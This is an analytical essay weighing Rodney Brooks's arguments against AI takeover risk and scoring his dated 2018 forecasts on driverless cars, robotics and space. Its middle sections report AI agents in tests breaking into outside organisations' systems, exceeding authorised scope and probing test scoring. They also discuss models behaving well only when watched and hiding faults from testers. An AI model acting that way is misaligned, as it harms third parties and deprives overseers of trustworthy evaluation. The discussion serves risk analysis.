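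Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied to Brooks in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that if the best plan for reaching the goals people set also causes those people problems, they must have left something they value out of the goals. The machine may be well aware of the problems, but it has no reason to avoid them because nothing in its goals refers to them.

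Brooks's own 2014 post supports this reply. In it, he wrote that understanding human goals, motivations and behaviour would be one of the keys to being evil towards people. Swindlers, for example, understand their victims well and still rob them.

In the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander points to things that already behave like the paper-clip machine. A modern corporation optimises for money, evolution for reproduction and politics for electability, and all of them neglect much of what people value. He warns against taking the comparison too far, partly because a corporation consists of people, who have their own values and sometimes refuse to do what its profits require.

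The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Popular accounts often obscure this distinction. In a list of Bostrom's theses, Quillette (2024) explains "orthogonal to" humanity's goals as "at variance with" them. That is a much stronger claim, because a machine whose goals are independent of its intelligence could have good ones.

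Showing that bad goals are likely requires a further argument about training. Developers reward a model for answers and actions that people approve of, rather than writing a rule that counts paper clips. A model trained this way might come to give weight to people's interests, or it might behave well only where someone is likely to check. Brooks's premise does not rule out the second result, and Bostrom's thesis does not show that it will happen.

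Brooks also objected to the proposed remedy. He described an unnamed researcher who kept calling for mathematical proof that AI systems share people's goals. Brooks thought this was unrealistic. He argued that large teams working for years cannot prove that hackers will never break into a 1,000-line program, so nobody will prove very much about a large AI system. He was reassured by the example of horses, which are stronger than people and have desires of their own. People have lived with horses and used them for thousands of years without proving a single theorem about them.

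He may well be right about proofs. Russell's research centre advocates "provably beneficial" AI, according to Fortune (2026), but in September 2026 Russell recommended a rule closer to the one for aeroplanes and medicines, whose makers must meet safety requirements before they can sell them. The comparison with horses is less comforting, because people have always been able to outthink a horse. Russell prefers to compare people with chimpanzees. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says chimpanzees cannot understand how humans could make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend things like nuclear weapons. If machines become much better planners than people, people will be in the position of the horses and the chimpanzees.

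### Premise 2: dangerous machines will arrive gradually

Bostrom's case depends on how fast machines improve as well as on their goals. He argued that machines would advance rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and that the first superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. Society would therefore have only one chance to get the machine's goals right.

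Brooks argues that annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, would come before murderous ones. He told Econlib he thought people would intervene before the last stage: "We'll change the world. We won't let it go that way." He compared the sudden appearance of an evil superintelligence to an inventor coming in from the backyard and telling his wife he has accidentally built a 747. A large technology requires many people and many earlier versions, and the earlier versions fail in ways that others can see and correct.

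However, the sequence depends on each generation of machines showing its faults, since a grumpy machine is a useful warning only if people can see that it is grumpy. If developers train away every fault they can detect, the remaining systems will either have no serious faults or have faults that nobody detected, and it may be hard to tell which. As systems become better at predicting what their testers will look for, the warnings could become rarer while the danger grows.

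The owners of a technology can have long experience of it and still be unprepared for its worst failure. *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* opens with Brooks's 2014 visit to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors had melted down after the tsunami of 2011. The reactors had no digital monitoring, so when they overheated the operators could not tell what was happening inside. Robots from iRobot went in and sent back pictures of the dials. Brooks told the story to contrast real dangers with imaginary ones. But the operating company had run the oldest reactor for 40 years, which gave it time to prepare for an emergency, and its executives were still apologising to visitors in 2014 for their failures after the tsunami.

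In 2026 AI companies received the kind of warnings Brooks expected. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to the Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

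These incidents do not show that AI systems are trying to take control of anything beyond the task in front of them. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The incidents also do not show that agents could keep control of outside systems once people tried to remove them. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that the bots are still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Human carelessness probably does explain much of what happened, but that is little comfort, since the usual argument for a takeover assumes that people will make mistakes in building and supervising the machines.

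The companies' response gives Brooks some support, because systems misbehaved in ways that fell far short of catastrophe, people noticed, and a company held back a newer system. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, then reported that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

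But the first pauses were short, and the incident of 20 September came about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Two days later it began to release the model, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The companies themselves decided when to pause and resume. Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

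Russell offered an explanation for this in New Delhi the same month. He believed that the heads of the main AI companies all wanted to "disarm", but that none could do so "unilaterally", because a competitor would quickly take the place of any company that stopped, and investors would remove its chief executive. If he is right, a company may understand a warning and still carry on.

A joint slowdown like the one Amodei proposed would remove part of that pressure. Russell welcomed the proposal but thought "slowing down" was the wrong description of what was needed, comparing it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier across the road that a company could pass only after demonstrating that its system was safe, and he said Amodei was really asking for this too in his essay. He was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei.

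Brooks's second premise is therefore more convincing as a description of the way dangerous machines will emerge than as an assurance that people will deal with them in time. The main question is how long it will take to get from a system that causes an embarrassing incident to one that people could not contain. Brooks expects this to take decades, which might be long enough for even a clumsy response to work. If it takes only a few years, governments would need rules in place before they could be sure the danger was real.

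### Premise 3: a takeover needs physical abilities that machines lack

Brooks's third premise relies most on his own work as a robot maker. His 2014 list of requirements for a malevolent AI included "dexterous hands and/or other tools" better than people's. His 2017 point that factories change slowly also supports this premise, because a program could not simply order them all to make paper clips. He regularly saw factory computers running Windows 3.0, from 1990. The launch system for American land-based nuclear missiles still used eight-inch floppy disks. Even in new factories, machines are connected by separate cables rather than an open network, so changing the layout takes weeks of work by consultants and then teams of people to rewire the equipment.

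*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, makes a similar argument about people. It argues that intellectuals who fear AI overrate intellect, and so never learn how often a plan that seems smart on paper fails once it depends on other people. This is a fair criticism of stories in which a superintelligence foresees everything.

Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, examined in turn the physical obstacles to human extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate. They wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". But according to the Los Angeles Times, all three routes require human action, and anyone who wanted to cause extinction would still have to overcome significant constraints.

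The usual reply is that software can act without a body, through networks, money and people. Brooks's own 2014 list allowed for "other tools" besides hands. The agents that entered external computer systems in 2026 had no bodies. A program with access to a bank account could pay people to do physical work, and most of them would not find it strange to get instructions and payment online.

Whether a machine could talk people into helping it is more contentious. Bostrom had suggested on an earlier Econlib programme that a superintelligence would understand human brains so well that it could trick people into trusting it. The host, Russ Roberts, told Brooks that this reminded him of a medieval view of God, who can do anything by definition. Brooks agreed, and said this was why he could not have arguments with Bostrom. They were right to object to an unlimited power of persuasion, but a machine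 would not need one. Fraudsters with ordinary abilities persuade strangers to send money every day, and a program no better at this could make far more attempts.

Brooks has also described how much of the physical world already depends on software and signals. He told Econlib that if the GPS satellites stopped working, the American electricity grid would break into isolated pieces and the country would face months of serious disruption. A listener replied that the United States depended on GPS less than Brooks had claimed. But if Brooks was right, a computer failure could do great physical damage without any robot. His factory examples are evidence on the other side, since old, disconnected equipment is hard to interfere with from a distance. The physical world probably contains plenty of both connected and disconnected systems, and neither his examples nor his critics' show which matter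 more.

Physical work would matter most after a takeover. Computers need electricity, spare parts and new chips, which people currently supply. A machine that killed everyone would soon stop running, so until robots can maintain power stations and chip factories, a system that planned well would avoid killing the people who can. If Brooks is right that robot hands will remain clumsy for years, this protection will last at least as long. Russell spoke to NDTV about an "army of robots" able to do anything they chose, and such an army would remove this protection.

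The same dependence protects people much less against losing control. Human rulers have always relied on others to grow their food, build their palaces and fight their wars. A system that controlled enough money, information and communications could in theory do the same until better robots arrived, or indefinitely. Brooks's third premise is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will wipe out humanity in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control of their future.

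### Recent statements, and no probability

Brooks has said little about catastrophe itself in recent years. *The Myth Buster*, a page on Robust.AI's website, reports an interview he gave to Newsweek after large language models became popular. He said the models do not know what is true, only "what words sort of work together", and that they will be "bullshitters" until someone finds a way to ground them in reality. He also said people must always be in the loop and keep agency over machines. He does not discuss takeover in his August 2026 essay on the four time scales, although he published it less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

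Brooks does not appear ever to have given a probability that AI will take over or cause human extinction, and his dated forecasts do not imply one. For example, someone could accept his "not in my lifetime" forecast about a robot with a six-year-old's understanding and still think that software without a body might become dangerous much earlier. When he said in 2014 that malevolent AI was centuries away, he did not say how confident he was.

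Some people who fear a catastrophe give figures for its likelihood. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at better than 10 per cent. Vermeer thinks such figures are "prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. This objection also applies to very low estimates, since anyone who says the risk is negligible has to assume a great deal about how machines and people will behave.

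Brooks would answer that people who claim a large risk have to produce the evidence. One reader of the 2017 essay complained that people could have used similar arguments to dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there had long been data for global warming, but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. Without that distinction, he said, people would be frozen by fear of every horrible future anyone could imagine.

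The demand for evidence is reasonable, but Brooks overstated how little there was. *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, published in Skeptic, begins its case with the point that nothing about the human brain is magical, so people can imagine eventually building machines with all the same abilities. Brooks accepts much of this. When another reader recalled his father's claim that the universe did not contain enough electrons to build a thinking machine, Brooks said that he would like to think he was a thinking machine himself, and that whether people could build one was a different question. The existence of brains does not prove that a machine could be far more intelligent than a person, but it makes it hard to maintain that there is no evidence at all, particularly since machines had already surpassed the best human players of chess and Go.

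In 2018 Brooks also told Econlib that none of the people who worried about superintelligence had ever worked on AI itself, so they did not know how hard it was. He named the physicist Max Tegmark and the astronomer Martin Rees. Robert Wiblin, a listener, pointed out in a comment that this was false, listing Russell, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and several other researchers who had published work on AI safety.

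The appeal to expertise has since grown much weaker. Russell told NDTV that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of enormous risk to humanity. According to Reuters and the Financial Times, Anthropic warned in a leaked draft of its share-sale prospectus that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Some sceptics suspect that such warnings are meant to raise share prices. Russell answered that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to invest in, Alan Turing expected machines to take control.

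Experts still disagree. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discusses that year's incidents and still thinks the "doomers" are wrong. Brooks can also say that many of those who raise the alarm build software and have little experience of getting machines to work in factories and homes. That was one of his better points in 2017, but it bears mainly on the third premise. It does not help settle whether a capable system would have goals that conflict with ours, or whether companies would stop in time.

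The missing probability matters most for what Brooks recommends. In 2017 he criticised people who wanted to regulate AI research or take immediate precautions against powerful AI. That position is easy to defend if he thinks the chance of a catastrophe this century is one in a million, but much harder if he thinks it is one in a hundred, because people routinely insure against smaller risks.

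## How the 2018 predictions are written and marked

Brooks has never put a probability on catastrophe, but on 1 January 2018 he published 43 dated predictions about smaller events, in three tables: 18 about cars, 14 about robotics and AI, and 11 about space travel. He complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild predictions about AI without having to answer for them, and he dated his own so that people could hold him to them. He chose 2050 as the end point because he would then be 95 and expected to be too tired to keep arguing about who had been right.

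### NET, BY and NIML

Brooks used three labels. NET, "no earlier than", means he thinks an event will not happen before the stated year. For example, he gave NET 2028 for driverless taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities. He is right if those services do not exist by the end of 2027, whether they arrive in 2028, in 2060 or never. BY means he thinks the event will have happened by the stated year. NIML, "not in my lifetime", works like NET 2050.

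Some rows combine labels to form a window. Brooks predicted a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. Other rows give separate dates for separate stages. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, he gave NET 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, NET 2030 for an expensive product and NET 2035 for an affordable one. The 43 rows contain 53 dates when each date is counted separately.

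Brooks expected arguments about definitions, with people claiming that events he had predicted for the future had already happened. He had recently seen a similar argument after tweeting that the last time people went to the Moon, they did so without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's tracking had used machine learning because it relied on Kalman filtering, which combines many imperfect measurements into a good estimate. Brooks disagreed because a Kalman filter saves nothing for use on later problems.

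He therefore defined some events precisely. A flying car had to be able to drive anywhere a car can. Someone in office clothes, with a few hours' training and no pilot's licence, also had to be able to take it 100 miles, mostly by air, without filing a plan. Companies now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels, which clearly do not qualify. Other definitions are much looser. Brooks's prediction about "dexterous" robot hands runs to 2040, but when a reader asked what would count as one, he called the reader pedantic and said he would know one when he shook hands with it.

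### The rule for judging difficulty

To choose his dates, Brooks asked how much of a technology already existed. He sorted ideas into three groups:

- If nobody has demonstrated the idea in a laboratory, it is "a long, long way off", even if the physics allows it.
- If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off.
- If versions are already in use at scale and most of the remaining work is gradual improvement, it may happen before too long, provided that people want it.

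By this rule, electric cars were easy. Manufacturers had over a century of experience with brakes, steering, seats and windscreen wipers, so they could keep most of the car's design. The Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger capsules travelling through tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, was hard because its builders would have to invent things nobody had demonstrated. They needed ways to seal the capsules, keep passengers alive inside them, let one capsule pass a station where another had stopped, and rescue people stuck a hundred miles from the nearest exit.

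Brooks admitted that the rule would have misled him about at least one technology. By the early 1990s engineers knew that the internet would run out of addresses, and by 1996 they had defined a replacement system, IPv6. The need was obvious and no technical obstacle remained, so by his reasoning everyone should have adopted it by about 2010. At the end of 2017 IPv6's share of traffic ranged from under 2 per cent to just over 20 per cent, depending on the kind of traffic.

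In 2018 some people took offence at Brooks's prediction that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent, and federal tax credits for buyers ended that September. The rule classified the engineering problem correctly, but Brooks could not use it to predict what Congress would do or what customers would want.

It also does not give a specific year. It explains why Brooks put a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog far in the future, but not why he chose 2048 instead of 2040. It fits some software badly too. The key paper behind large language models was only months old when he set his dates, yet millions of people were using such models by 2023, much sooner than it would suggest for an idea that had only just left the laboratory.

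### The colours

Every January Brooks copies the tables into a new post and colours the dates he thinks he can judge. Brooks (2020) explained the colours in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*. Green means he was accurate. Red means he was too pessimistic, because something happened before he said it could. Blue means he was too optimistic, usually because a BY date passed without the event. He used a paler blue for NET dates that had gone green but whose events had still not happened years later.

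The pale blue mark, for predictions that were too optimistic, does not fit the NET label. Brooks told a reader in 2018 that a NET date does not mean an event will occur in that year, so someone who uses one strictly cannot be too optimistic. Yet he often says he was, which treats the NET year as a rough guess at when the event would arrive, a harsher standard than the label requires. This does little harm to his general claim that technology takes longer than people expect, because events that take even longer than he expected support that claim and only red marks count against it.

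In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for cases where something that looks like his predicted event has arrived early but, in his view, falls short of what everyone had been promised. His main example is the driverless taxi. In 2018 he predicted that a service with pick-up and drop-off anywhere within some area of a major US city would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's driverless car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he did not count his prediction as wrong because remote staff help the cars. He explained in mid-2026 that in such cases "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions".

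The category is reasonable if the original prediction clearly excluded what has arrived, as it did with flying cars. It is more doubtful for taxis, because the row does not mention remote staff. The text above the table says that the milestones refer to "viable sustainable businesses", but that is a different test, and Brooks did not repeat it in the row.

### Marking early

Brooks had promised to tidy up the tables during 2026. In the mid-year post he retired them, because few dates were left in the near future, and marked seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He put one asterisk beside those dated 2026 or 2027 and two beside those dated 2028:

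- Driverless taxis will not be in 50 big US cities before 2028.
- No major city will ban parking and human drivers from a large area before 2027.
- Electric cars will not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027.
- No robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks will be in use before 2028.
- No robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house will be in use before 2028.
- The other two predictions are about space tourism.

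None of these calls looks reckless. In Brooks's account, Waymo served five cities in 2025, planned to reach ten in 2026, and would need to serve five times as many in 2027 to prove him wrong. For the two robot predictions, he argued that at least eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. But when he marks a 2028 prediction in 2026, he is using one forecast to judge another. If Waymo or a robotics company surprised him, he would have to take back the mark.

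Brooks now counts 19 predictions as open, going by separate dates rather than rows. Five are NIML, and the other 14 are dated 2030 or later. He will mention each one when its year comes up and will keep summarising progress in all three fields every January.

### The tally so far

Brooks coloured five predictions green in January 2019 and added none a year later. In January 2021 he admitted for the first time that he had been too pessimistic. He had predicted that venture capitalists would not realise before 2021 that a start-up needed more than "X + Deep Learning", meaning deep learning applied to some existing line of business, but many had realised it by then. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, called the prediction hot-headed and said he had made it while frustrated with investors. It is the only prediction he has plainly conceded was too pessimistic.

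In January 2022 Brooks marked the first driverless taxi prediction as correct and changed the mark on his prediction of a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars from correct to too optimistic. In 2024 he accepted language models as the "next big thing" in AI, which he had expected between 2023 and 2027. He also closed the Hyperloop prediction 26 years early because no company was still working on it. In January 2026 he conceded that he had been too optimistic about conversational machines. The seven early marks followed that summer.

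Brooks did not update his stated totals to reflect these changes. He copied the paragraph explaining the colours from one year to the next, so in January 2021 he still wrote that no date had turned red, although the table in the same post contained his admission about venture capitalists. His comments on each date give a better tally. The table below takes his verdicts at face value, including the early ones.

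| Kind of date | Made in 2018 | Closed by mid-2026 | Held | Failed | "Hemming and hawing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET or NIML | 42 | 25 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| BY | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

One of the 11 BY dates had no label in 2018. Brooks wrote only "2025" for the deployment of conversational agents, but he has since treated that date as a deadline.

### Why NET dates are easy to pass

Of the 43 rows, 27 have only NET ("no earlier than") dates and six are NIML ("not in my lifetime"). Brooks can be wrong on those 33 rows only if an event happens sooner than he said. Someone who thought none of these events would ever happen would have given the same answers and received the same marks.

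Brooks knew that BY dates were riskier. In 2018 he told a reader that he felt comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had used too many BYs. The order of two NET dates doesn't imply the order of the events. One reader objected that dog-like intelligence had evolved long before skilled hands, yet Brooks had dated the robot dog NET 2048 and the hands NET 2030. Brooks answered that with NET dates he had "in some sense" not specified an order. But when another reader called the sequence of the predictions more informative than the dates, he agreed that sequence had been part of his analysis.

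Unexpected events also tend to help a NET date, because most of them cause delay. In January 2021 Brooks refused to let optimistic forecasters blame Covid for their failures. He argued that every technology meets unforeseen obstacles, and that his predictions were about people underestimating them. This is a fair reply to someone who promised a product by 2020, but the same obstacles also make a NET forecast succeed, whether or not the forecaster understood the technology.

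Sometimes a NET date holds because nobody pursues the technology. Brooks had thought that reserved motorway lanes, and garages where cars park themselves, would be the quickest ways to get some driverless cars into use. Companies instead pursued cars that could drive anywhere, and both ideas made little progress, so his dates held even though he had misjudged how the industry would develop. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he really deserved credit for predicting that they would not happen for a while.

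The BY dates test whether he can also say when something will happen. Six of the nine BY predictions he has closed were correct, but three of those six prove little. One, made on the first day of 2018, was that academics would be discussing the limits of deep learning by 2017, and he noted that they already were. The other two were about what journalists would write.

Brooks got three predictions wrong. One was for a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and avoids recognisable patterns, which he expected in laboratories no earlier than 2023 and in wide use in 2025. He allowed only two years between the stages because people already had devices such as the Amazon Echo at home. He rarely expects deployment to be fast, and by his own account he was too optimistic this time. The other two were about space travel. He expected a second US company to launch people into orbit by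 2022, but this first happened in 2024. He also expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by the end of 2026, which will not happen. His other space predictions that have fallen due have held.

Two BY dates are still open. One is for a city ban on human drivers by 2031, which Brooks thinks is "in grave danger" because he knows of no city that has considered the idea, except perhaps Singapore. The other is for dexterous robot hands by 2040, next to which he wrote "I hope!"

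### Comparison with industry executives

Brooks also tracks a second set of forecasts alongside his own. In March 2017 he copied a list of predictions about self-driving cars, made mostly by car and technology executives, from a website that collected them. The dates for 12 of 21 predictions had passed by January 2021, and for 17 of 23 a year later. In January 2026 Brooks put the count at 18 of 20. None of them had come true, even late. The total number of predictions varies partly because he could not fit the whole list on his first slide.

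The same slow progress largely explains both the executives' misses and Brooks's 23 out of 25. The executives predicted that something would happen by a certain year, while most of Brooks's predictions said that something would not happen before a certain year. On cars, Brooks made only one prediction of the executives' type, the city ban by 2031, and he expects to miss it.

The list is still useful because it shows that people disputed his NET dates. If everyone in 2018 had expected driverless cars to take decades, he would have deserved no credit for saying that they would not be everywhere in four years. But major companies were promising the opposite, and investors were funding them. Someone else had also compiled the list, so he did not select the forecasts to make the forecasters look foolish.

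But executives with cars to sell and investors to attract are easy to beat. Brooks's tables do not compare his predictions with those of informed people who had no product to promote and who answered the same questions on the same day, which would be a harder test.

### What a score would need

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it turned out false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

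Suppose someone makes 20 NET claims and 19 hold. If the forecaster was 95 per cent sure of each, every success adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and the failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum is 0.95, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.0475. At 80 per cent, each success adds 0.04 and the failure adds 0.64, so the score is 0.07. Someone who gave every claim 50 per cent would score 0.25 whatever happened.

Brooks did not give probabilities in his tables. In 2018 a reader involved in the forecasting site Metaculus asked him whether the dates could be turned into probabilities, for instance by treating each as the point at which the event became 50 per cent likely. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before their NET dates, which would make it easy to mark him right or wrong. Taken literally, a probability of 100 per cent gives a score of 0.05 in the example, slightly worse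 than 95 per cent does. Under the logarithmic score, another common measure, a single wrong prediction at 100 per cent brings an infinite penalty.

He probably did not mean it literally. If he was about 95 per cent sure of each date, he should have expected one or two failures among the 25 NET and NIML dates closed so far, and he has had one or two, depending on the taxi prediction. That would be very good judgement, but the dates are not 25 separate tests. If no driverless taxi service exists in one city, there cannot be services in ten or 50, so several predictions succeed or fail together.

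The taxi prediction also shows how much a single mark can change the score. At 95 per cent confidence, 25 claims with one failure get a score of 0.0385. If Waymo's service counts as a second failure, the score is 0.0745, almost twice as bad. Both scores are still far better than the coin-tosser's.

A person who believed that nothing on the list would ever happen would get the same score on these claims as an equally confident Brooks. Telling them apart would require knowing how likely Brooks thought each event was in the years after its NET date. Someone who thinks an event will probably happen by 2035 and someone who doubts it will happen this century could both label it NET 2032. Without those probabilities, nobody can calculate Brooks's Brier score, check whether the things he thought 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time, or say whether he chose his years well or merely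 late enough to be safe.

### Who marks the marker

Brooks marks his own predictions, sometimes generously. The clearest case is his prediction of the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning". In January 2022 all the candidates he saw were derived from deep learning, including the transformer, the design behind large language models. He wrote that he would be "terribly disappointed" if nothing else arrived, and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Two years later he named language models as the next big thing and marked the prediction correct, although they had become big while still being deep learning.

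He was also lenient in marking his prediction that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. He counted it as met because of coverage such as an article in The Economist about people coming to understand AI's limitations, but a technology can be oversold without its era being over.

At least one date has changed, although Brooks wrote in January 2026 that he had not altered the text of the first three columns since 2018. The original post and the 2020 and 2021 scorecards dated the first driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major US city NET (no earlier than) 2022. Since January 2022 the date has appeared as NET 2021. This looks like a copying mistake and does not affect the result, because he judged that no such service existed at the end of 2021. An outside marker would probably have noticed the change.

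On other occasions Brooks has been strict with himself. For the prediction about taxis in 50 cities, he counted services that use remote staff, which made the prediction more likely to fail. He called himself too optimistic about the motorway lanes when he could have left that prediction marked green. He left his original post unedited, including its typing errors, and in January 2022 he asked in print whether confirmation bias had affected one of his judgements.

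These habits let anyone compare the 2018 tables with the later ones, as with the altered taxi date, and reach a different verdict from his. Few public forecasters give their critics as much to check. But Brooks also chose the questions. He considered predicting when Bitcoin, which had traded above $14,000 the day before he published, would fall to $200. He left it out because he had no expertise in the subject, and says this was wise. That was a sensible choice, but a forecaster who can skip the questions he finds difficult will have a better record than one who must answer whatever he is asked.

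His newer predictions will be harder to mark because they describe directions instead of dated events. He added five in 2025, covering the decade to 1 January 2036. One is that robot hands will stay "pathetic". Brooks has since noted that hands could improve a lot and still be pathetic, but he has not said how good they would have to be to prove him wrong.

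## Driverless taxis: forecasts and results since 2018

Brooks predicted that no major US city would have an ordinary driverless taxi service before 2032. By 2024 people in San Francisco were using a very similar service. He has not marked the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars. His five taxi predictions therefore need two scores each, one for cars that drive with no human help and one for cars that can get remote help.

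### The five predictions

The dates below, all of them NET ("no earlier than"), come from the original post of 1 January 2018.

| Prediction | Date | Brooks's comment in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up and drop-off points and limits on weather and time of day | NET 2022 | The stops will be marked like bus stops |
| Such services over wider areas in 10 major US cities, in cars that also work with drivers at other times | NET 2025 | Depends on when sensors become cheap enough |
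| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | The start and the spread will be very slow |
| A service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in one major US city, even within a restricted area | NET 2032 | Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already do this |
| Services on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | Unless those areas ban parking and human drivers first |

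Brooks's later tables mistakenly give the first date as NET 2021, but this does not affect the marks. Of the two services that might count as the first, one opened to the public in October 2020 and the other began charging in 2022, and neither date falls between the two versions of the prediction.

The order of the dates reflects how Brooks thought driverless cars would spread. He expected cities to adapt to them with special lanes, zones closed to human drivers and new rules about stopping. Companies would start in small areas with marked stops, perhaps only at quiet times and in good weather, and might hire drivers for the same cars at other hours. He thought letting passengers get in and out anywhere would be harder, so he dated it four years after limited services in 50 cities.

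The same table covers electric cars. Brooks predicted that they would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, and their share peaked at 10.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

### From Munich to a suburb of Phoenix

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. People sat inside but kept their hands off the controls. Brooks wrote in 2018 that researchers had spent the next 30 years mostly on the driving, and had done very little on picking people up, dropping them off or dealing with passengers who were not drivers. Uber's self-driving cars had recently been carrying two people in the front seats. Waymo had begun to run cars with nobody in them on public roads around Phoenix only in the last weeks of 2017.

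In 2019 Waymo started carrying a limited group of customers without a driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and in October 2020 it opened the service to the public. Headlines announced the arrival of driverless taxis, but Brooks refused to count the service as one because one of those news stories said the cars still had remote overseers, and Waymo would not say directly that each overseer looked after more than one car. He also thought the scale trivial, since by his account the company had aimed for only 100 rides a week by the end of 2020.

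In the same scorecard, Brooks listed nine questions for reporters to ask any company that claimed to have driverless cars. They included whether an employee sat in the car, whether someone could remotely stop it or guide it out of trouble, whether another vehicle followed it, and whether passengers could change their destination. A year later he marked his first taxi prediction correct, saying that no service existed "in any meaningful way, even in Chandler".

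### Cruise's rise and closure

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, was the first company to run a regular service in the middle of a major city. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (2023) describes three rides he took in San Francisco one evening in May 2022. The service ran from about 10.30 at night until five in the morning, in good weather. The cars avoided busy streets and tended to make three right turns rather than a left turn across traffic, so journeys took about twice as long as with a human driver. On his last ride the car stopped next to some construction work, and he had to walk into the traffic to get in. He still called the service "truly driverless" and congratulated Cruise, while noting that it had about 32 vehicles and was losing $5 million a day.

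In 2023 Cruise and Waymo both began selling rides in San Francisco around the clock to people who had signed up on an app. Brooks took about three dozen more rides with Cruise that year. He wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (2023) that on every ride the steering wheel turned as though a ghost were sitting behind it. On his last ride, in October, he briefly thought another car was going to hit him. He suspected that Cruise's cars stopped dead when a collision looked likely so that the company could not be blamed, but he had no proof.

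In early October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi drove over the person and then, trying to pull off the road, dragged them about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless operations later that month. Brooks (2024) recorded in his January 2024 scorecard that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, stepped down in November and that the company laid off 900 of its 3,800 employees in December. GM closed the taxi programme a year later, after nearly a decade and $10 billion in spending.

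California suspended Cruise but not Waymo, though many people took Cruise's failure as a verdict on the whole industry. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a 2024 column in the Los Angeles Times, said that sceptics had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered driverless taxis off the streets. Some months before the accident, Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated* had made the opposite case, reporting that Waymo hoped to grow from 10,000 trips a week to 100,000 by the summer of 2024. Waymo was halfway to that target in May 2024 and well past it by April 2025. The article had also featured Cruise's expansion plans, so neither side was right about both companies.

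### Waymo's growth

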